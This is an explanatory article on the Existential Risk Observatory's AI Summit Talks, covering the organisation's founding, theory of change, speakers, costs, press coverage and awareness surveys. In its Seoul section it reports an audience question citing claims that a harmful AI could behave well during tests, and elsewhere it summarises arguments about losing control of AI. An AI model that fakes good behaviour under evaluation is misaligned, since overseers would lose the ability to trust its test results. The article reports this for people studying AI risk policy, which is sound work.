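# The Existential Risk Observatory's AI Summit Talks

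## The Observatory, the government summits and the case for informing the public

The AI Summit Talks are talks and debates on whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction and what governments should do about it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a small non-profit in Amsterdam, has held them since October 2023, timing each to one of the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England that autumn. Researchers such as Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark speak alongside journalists and politicians, and members of the public can sign up to attend.

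An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI are the usual candidates. The Observatory assumes that the world would be safer if more people had heard of such risks.

### The organisation

Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable energy engineer by training, founded the Observatory in May 2021. He had already started and sold a company in smart charging for electric cars. According to his profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Otto Barten*, he started the Observatory when he concluded that existential risks mattered even more than climate change.

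Barten posts under his first name, Otto, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. His August 2021 post, *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory* (Otto, 2021), described a self-funded foundation of seven people: a board of three, two researchers, a conference organiser and a content marketer. The foundation was looking for an intern and a freelance press officer. It has stayed small. In late 2024 Barten wrote that established funders had given it only modest amounts and that it had about five months' money left.

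Its scope was wide at the start. The Observatory's first conference, held online in October 2021, brought together academics who study existential risk, the head of a climate organisation and a campaigner against nuclear weapons. Its early social media campaigns tried out messages about pandemics and climate as well as AI. The press work was Dutch, because that was where the founders knew people. AI soon took over. By late 2024 Barten described the mission simply as reducing existential risk from AI, and the Observatory has since worked with MIT FutureTech, a research group, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, on an overview of the specific ways in which AI might cause extinction, as it explains in the notice for Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Existential Risk Talk + Drink!*

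### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its work should lead to the result it wants. The Observatory's 2021 version starts from Otto's argument that most people did not know the concept of existential risk or where the largest risks lay. The researchers who did know understandably put research first, so nobody in particular was responsible for explaining the subject to a general audience, and the Observatory knew of no other organisation devoted to doing so.

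The Observatory argued that more articles in major newspapers would make more people aware of existential risk, and that wider awareness would have five effects. More talented people would choose to work on the problem. Private donors and governments would provide more money. More institutes would work on it. People and organizations that already knew of the risk in principle would give it higher priority. Finally, a more diverse group would enter the field, which the Observatory expected to make humanity's response more robust.

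The post gives no figures for any of the five effects, and they require different audiences. A few hundred well-placed readers could supply a small research field with recruits, a donor or a new institute. Government budgets and political priority probably depend on far more people, or else on the columnists and politicians to whom many people listen. The Observatory moved towards reaching the public through such influential people. In a 2022 update, it wrote that most of the informing happened through personal contact with leaders of the public debate, who then informed others. It had held an informal drinks evening at which journalists, opinion leaders and effective altruists could talk, and judged that it had worked very well. By then, one leading columnist had written about existential risk from AI, and another journalist had proposed a debate at a leading debating centre. This connects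 the Observatory's theory about newspapers to its programme of events, because if a handful of journalists pass the message on to everyone else, an event with those journalists may be more useful than another op-ed.

Regulation is central to the case for informing the public that Barten made in late 2024, though it was not among the five effects listed in 2021. He argued that low public awareness is a major reason why laws to reduce the risk fail. His example was SB-1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the state's governor vetoed that year. "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" he asked. The later argument requires more of the public than the earlier one, because voters have to care enough for politicians to notice, while a potential researcher only has to learn that the field exists.

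The Observatory at first measured its progress by counting articles. From December 2022 it instead used surveys, counting people as aware if they named AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of human extinction within 100 years. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk), Otto reported that awareness had risen from 7% to 24%.

### Newspapers first, and a target of 25%

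Otto gave two reasons for starting with traditional media. A newspaper article leaves room for a careful message, whereas a social media post may get no attention unless it is more sensational than its author would like. A newspaper also provides both an audience and credibility. The Observatory also paid for social media campaigns that reached about 300,000 people, partly to spread its print articles further and partly to find out which way of telling the story worked best.

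The Existential Risk Observatory's first measure of success was the number of articles in major Dutch outlets that mentioned existential risk in a relevant context. It aimed to increase that number by at least 25% by the end of the first quarter of 2022, and it reported in a post on its results and 2022 targets that it had succeeded. It counted seven articles on existential risk and AI that had appeared in the Dutch national print press during 2021 without its help. It had added two op-eds of its own, an increase of 29%. One appeared in *De Telegraaf*, which it described as the country's largest newspaper, and the other in *Het Parool*, an Amsterdam daily.

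The arithmetic is right, but the base is tiny. One op-ed would have produced a 14% rise and two were enough to pass the mark, so in practice the target was to publish two articles. The comparison also changed slightly. The original target was framed as articles per unit of time, which suggests growth from one period to the next, while the result compares a single year with and without the Observatory's own contributions. Because those contributions account for the whole increase, the figure measures the Observatory's output, not whether other journalists wrote more as a result or whether readers took anything in.

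The post relied on general research to gauge the effect on readers. The two newspapers claimed about 1.2 million readers between them, equal to some 12% of Dutch people aged 20 to 65. The Observatory cited findings that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed and that about half of these changes last. Those numbers would give between 90,000 and 120,000 lasting changes of mind. This assumes that every claimed reader read the piece and that an argument about human extinction persuades people as well as the op-eds in the research did, and neither assumption is likely to hold in full.

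The two op-eds are better evidence for the more modest claim that outsiders with little money could get the subject into large newspapers. The Observatory found academics willing to co-operate, hired a freelance press officer with experience in journalism, wrote the pieces with their help, approached journalists who had shown an interest, and submitted again after a refusal. One op-ed carried the name of an academic from a well-known Dutch university, which the Observatory thought gave it extra weight.

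### The feared side effects

In the 2021 post, Otto expected resistance from people who shared his concern about extinction. He wrote that some of them might fear that careless publicity would cause panic, depression or passivity, make the topic party-political, or crowd out other important issues.

He replied that the experiment had already taken place, since books on existential risk were on sale and *The Guardian*, *The Economist* and *The New Yorker* had all run articles on the subject. The Observatory had looked at how people responded to these articles on social media and had not seen the feared effects to any significant extent. He therefore expected more such articles to do little harm if they were written responsibly and in line with the research.

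This reply is partly convincing, but the Observatory relied on it too heavily. A wave of panic after an article in *The Guardian* would probably have been visible online, and nobody seems to have found one. Beyond that, the evidence is thin. The post does not give the number of responses the Observatory read, how it chose them, or what it would have counted as a bad sign. Some of the feared effects would also be hard to see in online responses. A reader who gives up hope is unlikely to post a comment about it. A topic becomes party-political over years, once parties and lobbies find a use for it. Crowding out would show up in the balance of coverage across many subjects, not in the replies to a single article. The Observatory also used reactions from a time when such articles were rare to predict what would happen if they became common.

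*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) bears on the worry about passivity. It tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents to see which would move people to act. Risks to jobs and to children had the highest potential, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. This does not show that talk of extinction makes people passive, because the least effective theme may still move people somewhat. The finding is a bigger problem for the Observatory's 2024 theory, which depends on public demand for regulation, than for its 2021 theory, which could work with only new researchers and donors.

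Two further worries concerned the message itself. One was about information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. The Observatory promised to leave out technical details, to point only to weaknesses that someone ought to fix, and to follow the content and style of what leading research institutes had already published. The other worry came from a reader of the results post, who noted that effective altruists had tended to avoid the press for fear that journalists would misunderstand them or fit their words into a story of their own. The Observatory replied that op-eds avoid much of this, and that more than 90% of the few dozen other mainstream articles it had seen were free of these faults. This figure is again the Observatory's own judgment, but a sceptic could check it by reading the articles.

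### Why a summit is a good place for a talk

Governments have held four summits in the series so far.

| Official name | Dates | Place | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | Republic of Korea and United Kingdom |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India as co-chair |
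| India AI Impact Summit | 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | India |

The dates of the New Delhi summit depend on which events are counted. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, from India's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), lists the whole week, and News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the event closed on the 20th. The prime minister's formal inauguration was scheduled for the 19th.

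To choose where to expand in 2022, the Observatory rated six countries on how much they needed its work and how well it could operate there. It rated Britain's need and its own capacity in France as low, and chose the Netherlands and the United States. Yet it held its first talks in England and a later one in Paris, apparently because the government summits were there.

Summits appeal to a small organisation partly because it knows their dates months ahead and can have speakers ready when reporters need something to write about. Most news about AI arrives without warning. According to the review of earlier research in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a paper on Swedish news, coverage of generative AI in English-language and mostly American outlets spiked around major technical breakthroughs, which a small organisation cannot foresee, and policy debates. Experience with climate policy suggests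 that summits also bring campaigners and reporters closer together. Lueck, Wozniak and Wessler (2016), in *Networks of Coproduction*, studied journalists and the press staff of environmental groups at the annual UN climate conferences, and found that the professional boundary between them blurred for a time, partly to the point of joint work. A single afternoon's debate, however, offers much less contact than a long conference.

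A summit's known date also attracts other side events, which compete for the same reporters. A side event is a meeting held near a summit in time or place but outside its official programme. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists more than 100 events alongside the Paris summit on its last day alone.

The other attraction was that few people could get in. Announcing the talk on the eve of the Bletchley summit, Otto complained that society would have no say in discussions about preventing human extinction, because the hosts had invited only 150 people. The public could take part in the debate next door instead. His complaint was overstated, since the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists civil society groups among the attendees. But the hosts chose these groups, and the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* likewise refers to "select" leaders from industry,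 academia and civil society.

An organisation that isn't invited to a summit needs another way to influence it. An insider strategy relies on direct access to officials, through advice, drafting, closed meetings or a seat at the summit. An outsider strategy uses the press and the public to put pressure on politicians or give them room to act. The talks are mainly part of an outsider strategy, though they overlap with the insider one. According to the notice for London Futurists' *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, several participants in the Bletchley summit would be on the panel or in the audience, and Barten says one purpose of the events is to inform policymakers.

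The complaint about closed doors has weakened somewhat as the summits have grown. Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026), in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, count 28 states and a few technology companies at the first summit, and more than 100 states and over 1,000 representatives in Paris. In New Delhi, according to NeGD, about 600,000 people attended in person. Most of them took no part in the negotiations. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* lists a separate plenary for leaders and a roundtable for chief executives. Still, a public debate held nearby is no longer the only way for an ordinary person to take part in a summit of that size. The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* already announces a large side event.

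## How the talks were organised, from London to Paris

The Observatory tried out most of its format in Amsterdam before any government held an AI summit. The main speaker, Connor Leahy, appeared by video link at Pakhuis de Zwijger, an events venue. Leahy was chief executive of Conjecture, a London company that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He explained why he thought AI was an existential risk and what his company was doing about it. A panel then discussed what the Netherlands and other countries should do. The Observatory streamed the evening on its YouTube channel, and a recording stayed online.

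According to Pakhuis de Zwijger, the panel included Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of the Dutch parliament, and Joep Meindertsma, a founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Parliament had unanimously accepted Dekker-Abdulaziz's recent motion asking for more research on AI safety. Politicians who are already interested in the subject, as she was, are the easiest to attract to such an evening but are not the ones who most need to hear about it.

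The AI Summit Talks kept the opening speaker, the panel, the politician and the live video, and added a summit date and journalists on the panel. The organisers announced these line-ups:

| Date | Place | Main talks | Politician or official | Journalists on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2023, 7.30 pm | Conway Hall, London | Roman Yampolskiy, Connor Leahy | Sir Robert Buckland MP | Tom Ough |
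| 31 October 2023, 2 pm | Wilton Hall, Bletchley | Stuart Russell, Connor Leahy | Ron Roozendaal, Dutch interior ministry | Hal Hodson, *The Economist* |
| 21 May 2024, noon in London | Online | Yoshua Bengio | Michelle Donelan, UK technology secretary | Will Henshall, *TIME*; Stijn Bronzwaer, *NRC Handelsblad*; Arjun Ramani, *The Economist* |
| February 2025 | Conservatoire des Arts et Métiers, Paris | Yoshua Bengio | Emma Verhoeff, Dutch foreign ministry | Billy Perrigo, *TIME*; Kenneth Cukier, *The Economist* |

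### Choosing the date and the speakers

The Conway Hall evening took place three weeks before the Bletchley summit, early enough for speakers to hope that a recommendation might reach someone preparing for it. The afternoon event at Wilton Hall, beside Bletchley Park, took place less than a day before the summit, when there was little time left to change anything but delegates and reporters were nearby. The Seoul edition began at 8 pm Korean time on the first day of the summit there, between the two days of meetings.

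Because the talks were held close to a summit, they also competed with other events. Connected by Data, a British group working on data policy, ran a workshop on an alternative agenda for Bletchley on the same Tuesday as the Wilton Hall talks. Its *Data Policy Digest* (2023) also lists sessions that day at the AI Fringe, a much larger programme of side events, on defining AI safety and evaluating AI.

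The famous scientist who headlined the talks served the same purpose as the professor whose name had appeared on one of the Observatory's first op-eds. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had written a well-known book on keeping AI under control. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the Observatory introduced him in Paris as the most cited computer scientist in the world. With speakers like these, a small foundation could ask a minister or an editor at *The Economist* to share the stage.

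Journalists made up a larger share of the panel as the series went on. The organisers announced one journalist among five panellists at Conway Hall, one among eight at Wilton Hall, three among six online and two among four in Paris. This fits the Observatory's belief that most people learn about existential risk through a few leaders of the public debate. A journalist on the panel has to think about the subject and discuss it in public with people who have studied it for years, while a reporter in the audience can leave after the keynote. But journalists may find it awkward to report on an event they took part in. The Observatory probably gave up some immediate coverage in the hope of better-informed coverage later.

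Elected politicians were harder to find. Buckland and Donelan are the only ones named in the announcements, and Donelan probably did not appear. Dutch civil servants took the place of politicians at Wilton Hall and in Paris. Such officials may know more about AI policy than most members of parliament, but they cannot speak as freely or vote on laws.

The public could register to attend the first three events for free, or watch livestreams from Conway Hall and Wilton Hall. The audience could ask the speakers questions. The organisers' registration page listed Wilton Hall's capacity as 260, while Otto offered 300 places.

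### Yampolskiy and Russell before Bletchley

For the evening at Conway Hall, the Existential Risk Observatory asked what the Bletchley summit should produce, and what the best and worst scenarios were for humanity. Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, was a natural choice to describe the worst. Twelve days earlier he had presented his position to legislators in Kentucky. In his slides, Yampolskiy (2023) lists what people would have to be able to do to control a highly capable AI system: explain its behaviour, understand the explanation, predict what the system will do next, verify that it works as intended and give it unambiguous instructions. He asks whether the problem might be unsolvable, and a later slide is headed "Uncontrollable". To support the point about instructions, he cites his 2021 paper with William Howe on the impossibility of unambiguous communication.

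If control requires everything on this list, one unattainable item is enough to make control impossible. The weak point is the step from perfect control to adequate control. Engineers safely run many systems that nobody can predict in every detail, and a proof that perfect control is impossible would not show how dangerous imperfect control must be. Yampolskiy would presumably answer that a mistake with a system far more intelligent than people could be the last one. If he is right, governments cannot solve the problem by agreeing on better tests, because no test could establish that such a system will stay under control.

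Russell asked governments for a much more familiar kind of intervention. At the CogX technology festival, seven weeks before Wilton Hall, he demanded that they step in to make sure unsafe AI systems can never "cause havoc on our species" (Fortune, 2023). He said humanity was behaving as if aliens had emailed to say they would arrive within a decade or two, and had received an out-of-office reply. He asked his listeners whether they would board an untested plane, and said that even sandwiches were much more heavily regulated than AI.

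Regulators know how to require tests, so a summit could act on Russell's comparison with aircraft. But aircraft testing works because engineers broadly understand how aircraft fail. Yampolskiy is pessimistic because he doubts that anyone can design tests that separate safe from unsafe AI, and a government that accepted his view would have to consider preventing the most capable systems from being built. Connected by Data records that governments and leading AI companies announced a plan for safety testing on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The plan was close to what Russell wanted, but officials had almost certainly drafted it before he spoke in Wilton Hall.

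Russell had little time to develop his case that afternoon. The event was to last 90 minutes, and London Futurists announced that a reply from Leahy and a panel of eight would follow his talk. If Russell and Leahy each spoke for 20 minutes, the panellists would have about six minutes apiece, less any time for audience questions. The panel was to include Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who invests in AI companies and helped found two organisations that study existential risk. An informal gathering at the Three Trees pub was planned for afterwards.

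There is reasonable but incomplete evidence that the announced speakers turned up. Robert Buckland put the description of the Conway Hall event on his own website, so he likely spoke there. Barten later named Russell among the people who had taken part in the Observatory's debates, and the organisers had announced Russell only for the Wilton Hall edition. It is less certain that Tegmark and Roozendaal took part, because neither is on the list that Otto posted, which included a "mystery guest" instead.

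After the summit, the Observatory held a smaller gathering in The Hague, where Barten explained the outcome to academics and policymakers over drinks. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, spoke there about the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. In its invitation, the Observatory cited Russell's view that governments had to act quickly to avoid "huge risks" from the most advanced AI.

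### Bengio during the Seoul summit

The third edition was held online, at a reasonable hour for viewers in Europe, Asia and the eastern United States. The Existential Risk Observatory announced that Michelle Donelan, then the British secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, would open the event, but she probably did not. Two days afterwards, the moderator, David Wood, thanked those involved in a blog post, *A potential goldmine of unanswered questions* (Wood, 2024). He named Bengio, all six panellists and two people who had helped behind the scenes, but not Donelan. He is unlikely to have left out a cabinet minister who had opened the event, though he might have forgotten a short recorded greeting.

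Wood also published the audience's 88 questions, several of which repeated or challenged Bengio's points. One person asked why Bengio was confident that evaluations, meaning tests of what an AI system can and will do, were insufficient. Another mentioned an article in *Science* that week, according to which a harmful AI could pretend to be well behaved during a test. Such a system could pass every evaluation and still be dangerous, so the objection applies to the kind of testing that Russell had compared with aircraft safety.

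As an alternative, Bengio proposed making AI safe by design, through what his listeners called a Bayesian AI scientist. This system would form theories about the world and estimate how likely each one was, without pursuing goals of its own. It resembles an oracle AI, which only answers questions. A listener pointed out that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had criticised oracles, and asked why those criticisms would not apply here. Someone else quoted Bengio as saying that the world was "too complicated to have hard guarantees", and asked how humanity would survive without them.

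The most difficult question for Bengio's proposal was political. A listener asked how, even if the design worked, anyone would stop other people from building an unsafe superintelligence. A safe design protects the world only if everyone capable of building a dangerous system uses it or agrees to build nothing. In slides from about the same time, Bengio called for an international agreement on risk thresholds and early warning signs, research to measure dangerous capabilities, and plans for responding when a system crosses a threshold. This goes further than Russell's demand for testing, because governments would have to decide beforehand what to do after a bad result, but it falls short of the global moratorium that one audience member thought most prudent.

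### Paris and the summits since

The debate in Paris took place under less favourable conditions. France had renamed its summit the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus towards investment and economic opportunity. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, organisations had to present their work on security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and delegates were told from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The summit largely lacked the discussion of extinction that had been under way at Bletchley, so a side event on the subject had to make up for that absence.

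In its notice for the *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio*, the Existential Risk Observatory complained that the summit had left the question of losing control over AI relatively unaddressed. The debate took place in the Abbé Grégoire lecture theatre of the Conservatoire des Arts et Métiers, a college and museum of science and technology in central Paris. The exact day in February is unclear, and the notice is the only source for the panellists' names. Barten hosted the debate himself. The panel of four was the smallest of the series, so each member had more time than the panellists at Wilton Hall.

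On the Thursday before the leaders met, Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report, written under his supervision, at another Paris college. According to The Sun (Malaysia), he warned that the race between technology companies could have harmful effects. He said that evidence was accumulating for risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and that in the longer term people might lose control over AI systems.

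By then the Future of Life Institute was also organising talks around summits. It had started a series of "AI Safety Breakfasts" in Paris six months before the French summit, with Russell as the first guest. Bello (2024), who led the institute's work on the summits, interviewed him about recent developments in AI and the summits. A series spread over months lacks the excitement of an event on the eve of a summit, but it lets organisers reach people while governments are still deciding what to discuss.

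The Observatory does not appear to have held an event for the New Delhi summit in February 2026. There is also no sign of one for the Geneva summit, which is still more than six months away. The Observatory has continued to hold talks that aren't tied to a summit. It held a 45-minute session on the different ways AI might cause extinction at the Trafalgar Tavern, a pub in south-east London. Drinks followed, and the first two were free.

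### Partners, funders and costs

Conjecture organised the two English events jointly with the Observatory and provided two speakers for each, Leahy and Andrea Miotti, its head of strategy and governance. Introducing a podcast interview with Leahy, who was going to the Bletchley summit, London Futurists described Conjecture as a for-profit company that aimed to scale up alignment research. Such a company has a commercial interest in governments worrying about alignment, although its founders may well have started it because they were worried themselves.

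Its people also had policies to promote. Miotti later became executive director of the campaign group ControlAI and lead author of *A Narrow Path*, a set of policy proposals on advanced AI. Conjecture's chief operating officer, Chris Scammell, was a principal author of *The Compendium*, a document on the dangers of AI. In *The Narrow Path*, Wood (2024) describes chairing a webinar on the two texts in November 2024, with Miotti and Scammell on the panel.

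Wood, who moderated all four editions, chairs London Futurists, a group that discusses how technology may change society. The group publicised the English events to its members and on its podcast. Speakers also came regularly from the Future of Life Institute. Three of the ten people announced for Wilton Hall had helped to found the Institute or worked for it, and two more came from Conjecture, so half the line-up came from two organisations that already wanted governments to act on extreme risks from AI. The organisers presented no one in the four line-ups as a sceptic about extinction. This made it easier for the panels to debate what to do than whether the danger was real, and a journalist who doubted the danger would have had to argue against specialists.

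Barten named three past funders of the Observatory: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a policy institute. He did not say which, if any, had paid for the talks. The ICFG also had a panellist at each of the English events, with policy analyst Eva Behrens at Conway Hall and chief executive Annika Brack at Wilton Hall.

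In the same appeal for donations, in late 2024, Barten estimated that the Observatory could organise one event for around $20,000, including the venue, speakers' travel and hotels, and the hours of work. That would be about $77 a seat for a full house of 260 at Wilton Hall. He also estimated that $35,000 would pay for roughly two articles in leading media and ten supporting pieces, so an event cost slightly more than one leading article and five supporting ones. An online event should have been considerably cheaper because it needed no hall or hotels.

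## Evidence on attendance, press coverage and public awareness

In a late 2024 appeal for donations, Barten wrote that the Observatory's events had helped "to shape the summits' narratives towards concern for existential risk" and would continue to do so. He gave no example. Such influence is hard to prove, but there should be some evidence of it in the audience, the press or the topics governments chose to discuss.

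### The audience and its questions

More than 250 people came to the first event at Conway Hall, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Announcing #AISummitTalks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*. The figure comes from an advertisement for the second event, but it is plausible for a free evening in London. Nobody seems to have published a count for Wilton Hall. The Existential Risk Observatory's registration page for Paris listed 48 sign-ups at one point, apparently before the event, so actual attendance may have been lower or higher.

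Attendance figures are a poor measure of influence, because one minister could have more influence than a hundred students. London Futurists promised that people from the Bletchley summit would be at Wilton Hall, but there is no public list of who came.

Wood published the questions from the online event in May 2024 in order of votes, and they provide more evidence about its viewers. Many viewers evidently knew the subject already, and several wanted advice on careers or funding in AI safety. About ten of the 88 entries promote the same scheme for aligning AI with a "symbolic knowledge graph", and probably came from one viewer. Very few people doubted the danger, although one asked how exactly AI would kill everyone and another asked about "the fear mongering crowd".

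Some viewers also complained. One asked people to stop interrupting the only woman on the panel, Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, and another criticized the lack of diversity among the speakers. A third thought Bengio had discussed his research in too much detail for an audience of policymakers, journalists and the general public. Someone also asked how the theorists' work would reach the companies developing AI, and warned that if it didn't, the speakers were "merely a talking shop".

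These are single comments, and Wood advised readers not to make much of the order. The complaint about technical detail is the most serious for the Observatory, which wants journalists to understand the argument well enough to pass it on. One or two viewers also submitted two versions of a question about whether it was more important to inform the public or senior decision makers, and the version with more votes came sixth.

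### Press coverage

No newspaper or broadcaster appears to have reported on the talks by name. Web searches in English and Dutch turn up event listings, forum posts and participants' own pages, such as Robert Buckland's, but no news stories. The searches could have missed a story behind a paywall, and a reporter could have used material from a talk without naming the source. However, Barten mentioned no press coverage of the events when he was asking for money, although he had good reason to mention any that existed.

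Other groups outside the summit did get press coverage that week. Connected by Data worked with ORG, a digital rights group, and the TUC, the British trade union federation, on an open letter calling for communities, civil society and workers to have a voice at Bletchley. More than 100 people and organisations signed it. The campaign's own log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries, including an exclusive in the *Financial Times*, three *Guardian* articles, the BBC's evening television news and the news agencies AP and AFP. The log somewhat overstates the coverage, since it includes syndicated copies and at least one article from after the week it is supposed to cover. Even a much stricter count would show far more coverage of the letter than of the talks.

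An open letter is easier to report than a panel discussion because it has a single demand, a list of signatories and a target, and a reporter can quote it without attending an event. The letter also criticized the government when reporters wanted critics. Some of the resulting coverage worked against the Observatory's message. The log includes a *Business Insider India* article whose headline calls the talk of AI wiping out humans "a big con".

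The speakers at the talks received plenty of attention elsewhere. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He credited Russell with making the case for existential risk eloquently before the summit in "various speeches and media interventions". Russell's Wilton Hall talk may have been one of those speeches, but Martin did not mention it, and Russell had been making the same case for months. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, had Bengio on a panel about the summit a week before Bletchley.

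The two kinds of coverage are easier to separate at the Seoul summit. Tegmark was on the Observatory's online panel, but he also attended the summit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, he spoke to *The Guardian* there and accused large technology companies of distracting attention from existential risk, as the tobacco industry had once delayed regulation. Reuters and Fox also carried his comments. He would almost certainly have given these interviews without the Observatory's event. In Paris, AFP's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) reported Bengio's warnings from the launch of the official safety report, and the story ran as far away as Kenya.

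### The summits' changing agendas

The Bletchley summit fits Barten's claim best. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the summit as bringing long-term risks to the forefront of the discussion. Mercedes Bunz likewise wrote in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* that the summit's discussions were primarily about long-term concerns.

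Given the dates, the talks probably deserve little credit for this. *On the UK Summit* records that Matt Clifford of the prime minister's office shared the summit's objectives on 10 September 2023, a month before the evening at Conway Hall. They already included a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The Observatory's speakers could still have affected the tone of the discussion, though not its subject. Between the two English events, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech introducing the summit. According to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, he spoke of the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and told people not to lose sleep over it. He attributed the warnings about AI's dangers to the intelligence services.

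Martin found a polite but fundamental disagreement about existential risk at Bletchley between people who feared extinction, optimists such as Meta's delegation, and a middle group, including himself, who saw many separate and manageable problems. He thought world leaders would one day have to decide whether to make existential risk the central focus of policy, but had not yet done so.

After Bletchley the summits moved away from the Observatory's position, as their changing names suggest. In July 2024, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had given lower priority to misuse and loss of control in favour of openness and innovation. The Observatory had held three of its four summit events by then, and Barten made his claim several months later. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* criticised the Paris programme for leaving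 out any follow-up from companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Some observers were delighted, including MacCarthy (2025), who welcomed the chance to marginalise existential risk for good in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*.

The shift might have been faster without the talks, as Barten could argue, but nobody can check this. He could also fairly say that a small foundation cannot be blamed for French industrial policy. But if large political forces explain what happened in Paris, they probably explain what happened at Bletchley too, and the part of his claim about the future did not come true in Paris.

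Safety was still discussed at the summits. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Bengio opened a panel on the latest safety report during the week of the New Delhi summit, alongside Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the head of Britain's AI Security Institute. He had that platform because of the report, which was an official scientific one.

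### What the surveys can show

The Observatory has better data on articles and videos than on its events. For its 2023 media study, Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video about AI risk, and then answered again. Georgiadis counted awareness as higher if a person newly mentioned AI or moved it up the list. By this measure, awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the article or video, and in 40% on average. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

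The study had no control group, which would have been people who answered the same questions twice but read about something else in between. Someone who has just read an article on AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked about extinction a few minutes later, whether or not the article changed their mind. Participants on Prolific, the survey platform, are also unusual. One reader of the study pointed out that they are quite liberal and quite educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

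In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven media items. An article in *The Economist* raised awareness in 52% of those who read it, and two Fox News items did so in about 30%. Trusted outlets generally did better, which supports the Observatory's preference for established newspapers. The Observatory's own article in *TIME*, by Barten and Yampolskiy, increased readers' estimates of the chance of extinction by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 11 for an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in the same magazine.

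By late 2024 Barten was reporting conversion rates of between 34% and 50%. A conversion rate is the share of people who newly connect AI with human extinction after one media item. He said about half of this effect lasted. The 2023 study had taken that proportion from earlier research without measuring it, and Barten did not say whether he had since tested it himself. He surveyed only 50 people for each item, so each rate has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, and the articles with the highest and lowest rates may have been equally persuasive.

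The longest series of survey figures covers awareness in the United States, and its latest result was online by 19 August 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory gives a sample size of 300 for these surveys. The last column shows the 95% interval for each change, a range that allows for chance differences between samples.

| Survey | Aware | Change | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
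| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | +0.3 to +9.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | −2.5 to +8.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | +2.7 to +15.3 |
| 2026, by August | 34% | +10 | +2.8 to +17.2 |

Both English events took place between the second and third surveys. Measured awareness rose 3 points that year, which is within sampling error, so actual awareness may not have risen at all. The latest increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Barten tentatively attributed it to faster progress in AI and what he called "the rogue AI summer", together with the media attention it received. He did not mention the talks. The Observatory had earlier linked the spring 2023 rise to coverage of ChatGPT.

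Even a sharp rise in awareness after Bletchley would have been weak evidence for the talks, because the surveys covered Americans and the events took place in Europe or online. Barten calls the method rough and says the 34% is not very meaningful on its own. When the Existential Risk Observatory published the 24% figure, one reader objected that people might know the argument about AI but consider other dangers more likely. Another thought that if a quarter of the public put AI in their top three, raising awareness was almost done. Barten disagreed with the second reader because he still thought majority support for regulation aimed at extinction risk was unlikely.

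### What an event has to achieve

At Barten's price of $20,000, an event for 250 people costs $80 per person. If we assume, very generously, that everyone arrives without a view on AI and leaves lastingly persuaded, that is also the cost per person persuaded. To match it, the $35,000 package of articles that Barten quoted would have to lastingly persuade about 438 people. At conversion rates of 34% to 50%, with half of the conversions lasting, 17% to 25% of readers would stay persuaded, so the package would need roughly 1,750 to 2,600 readers.

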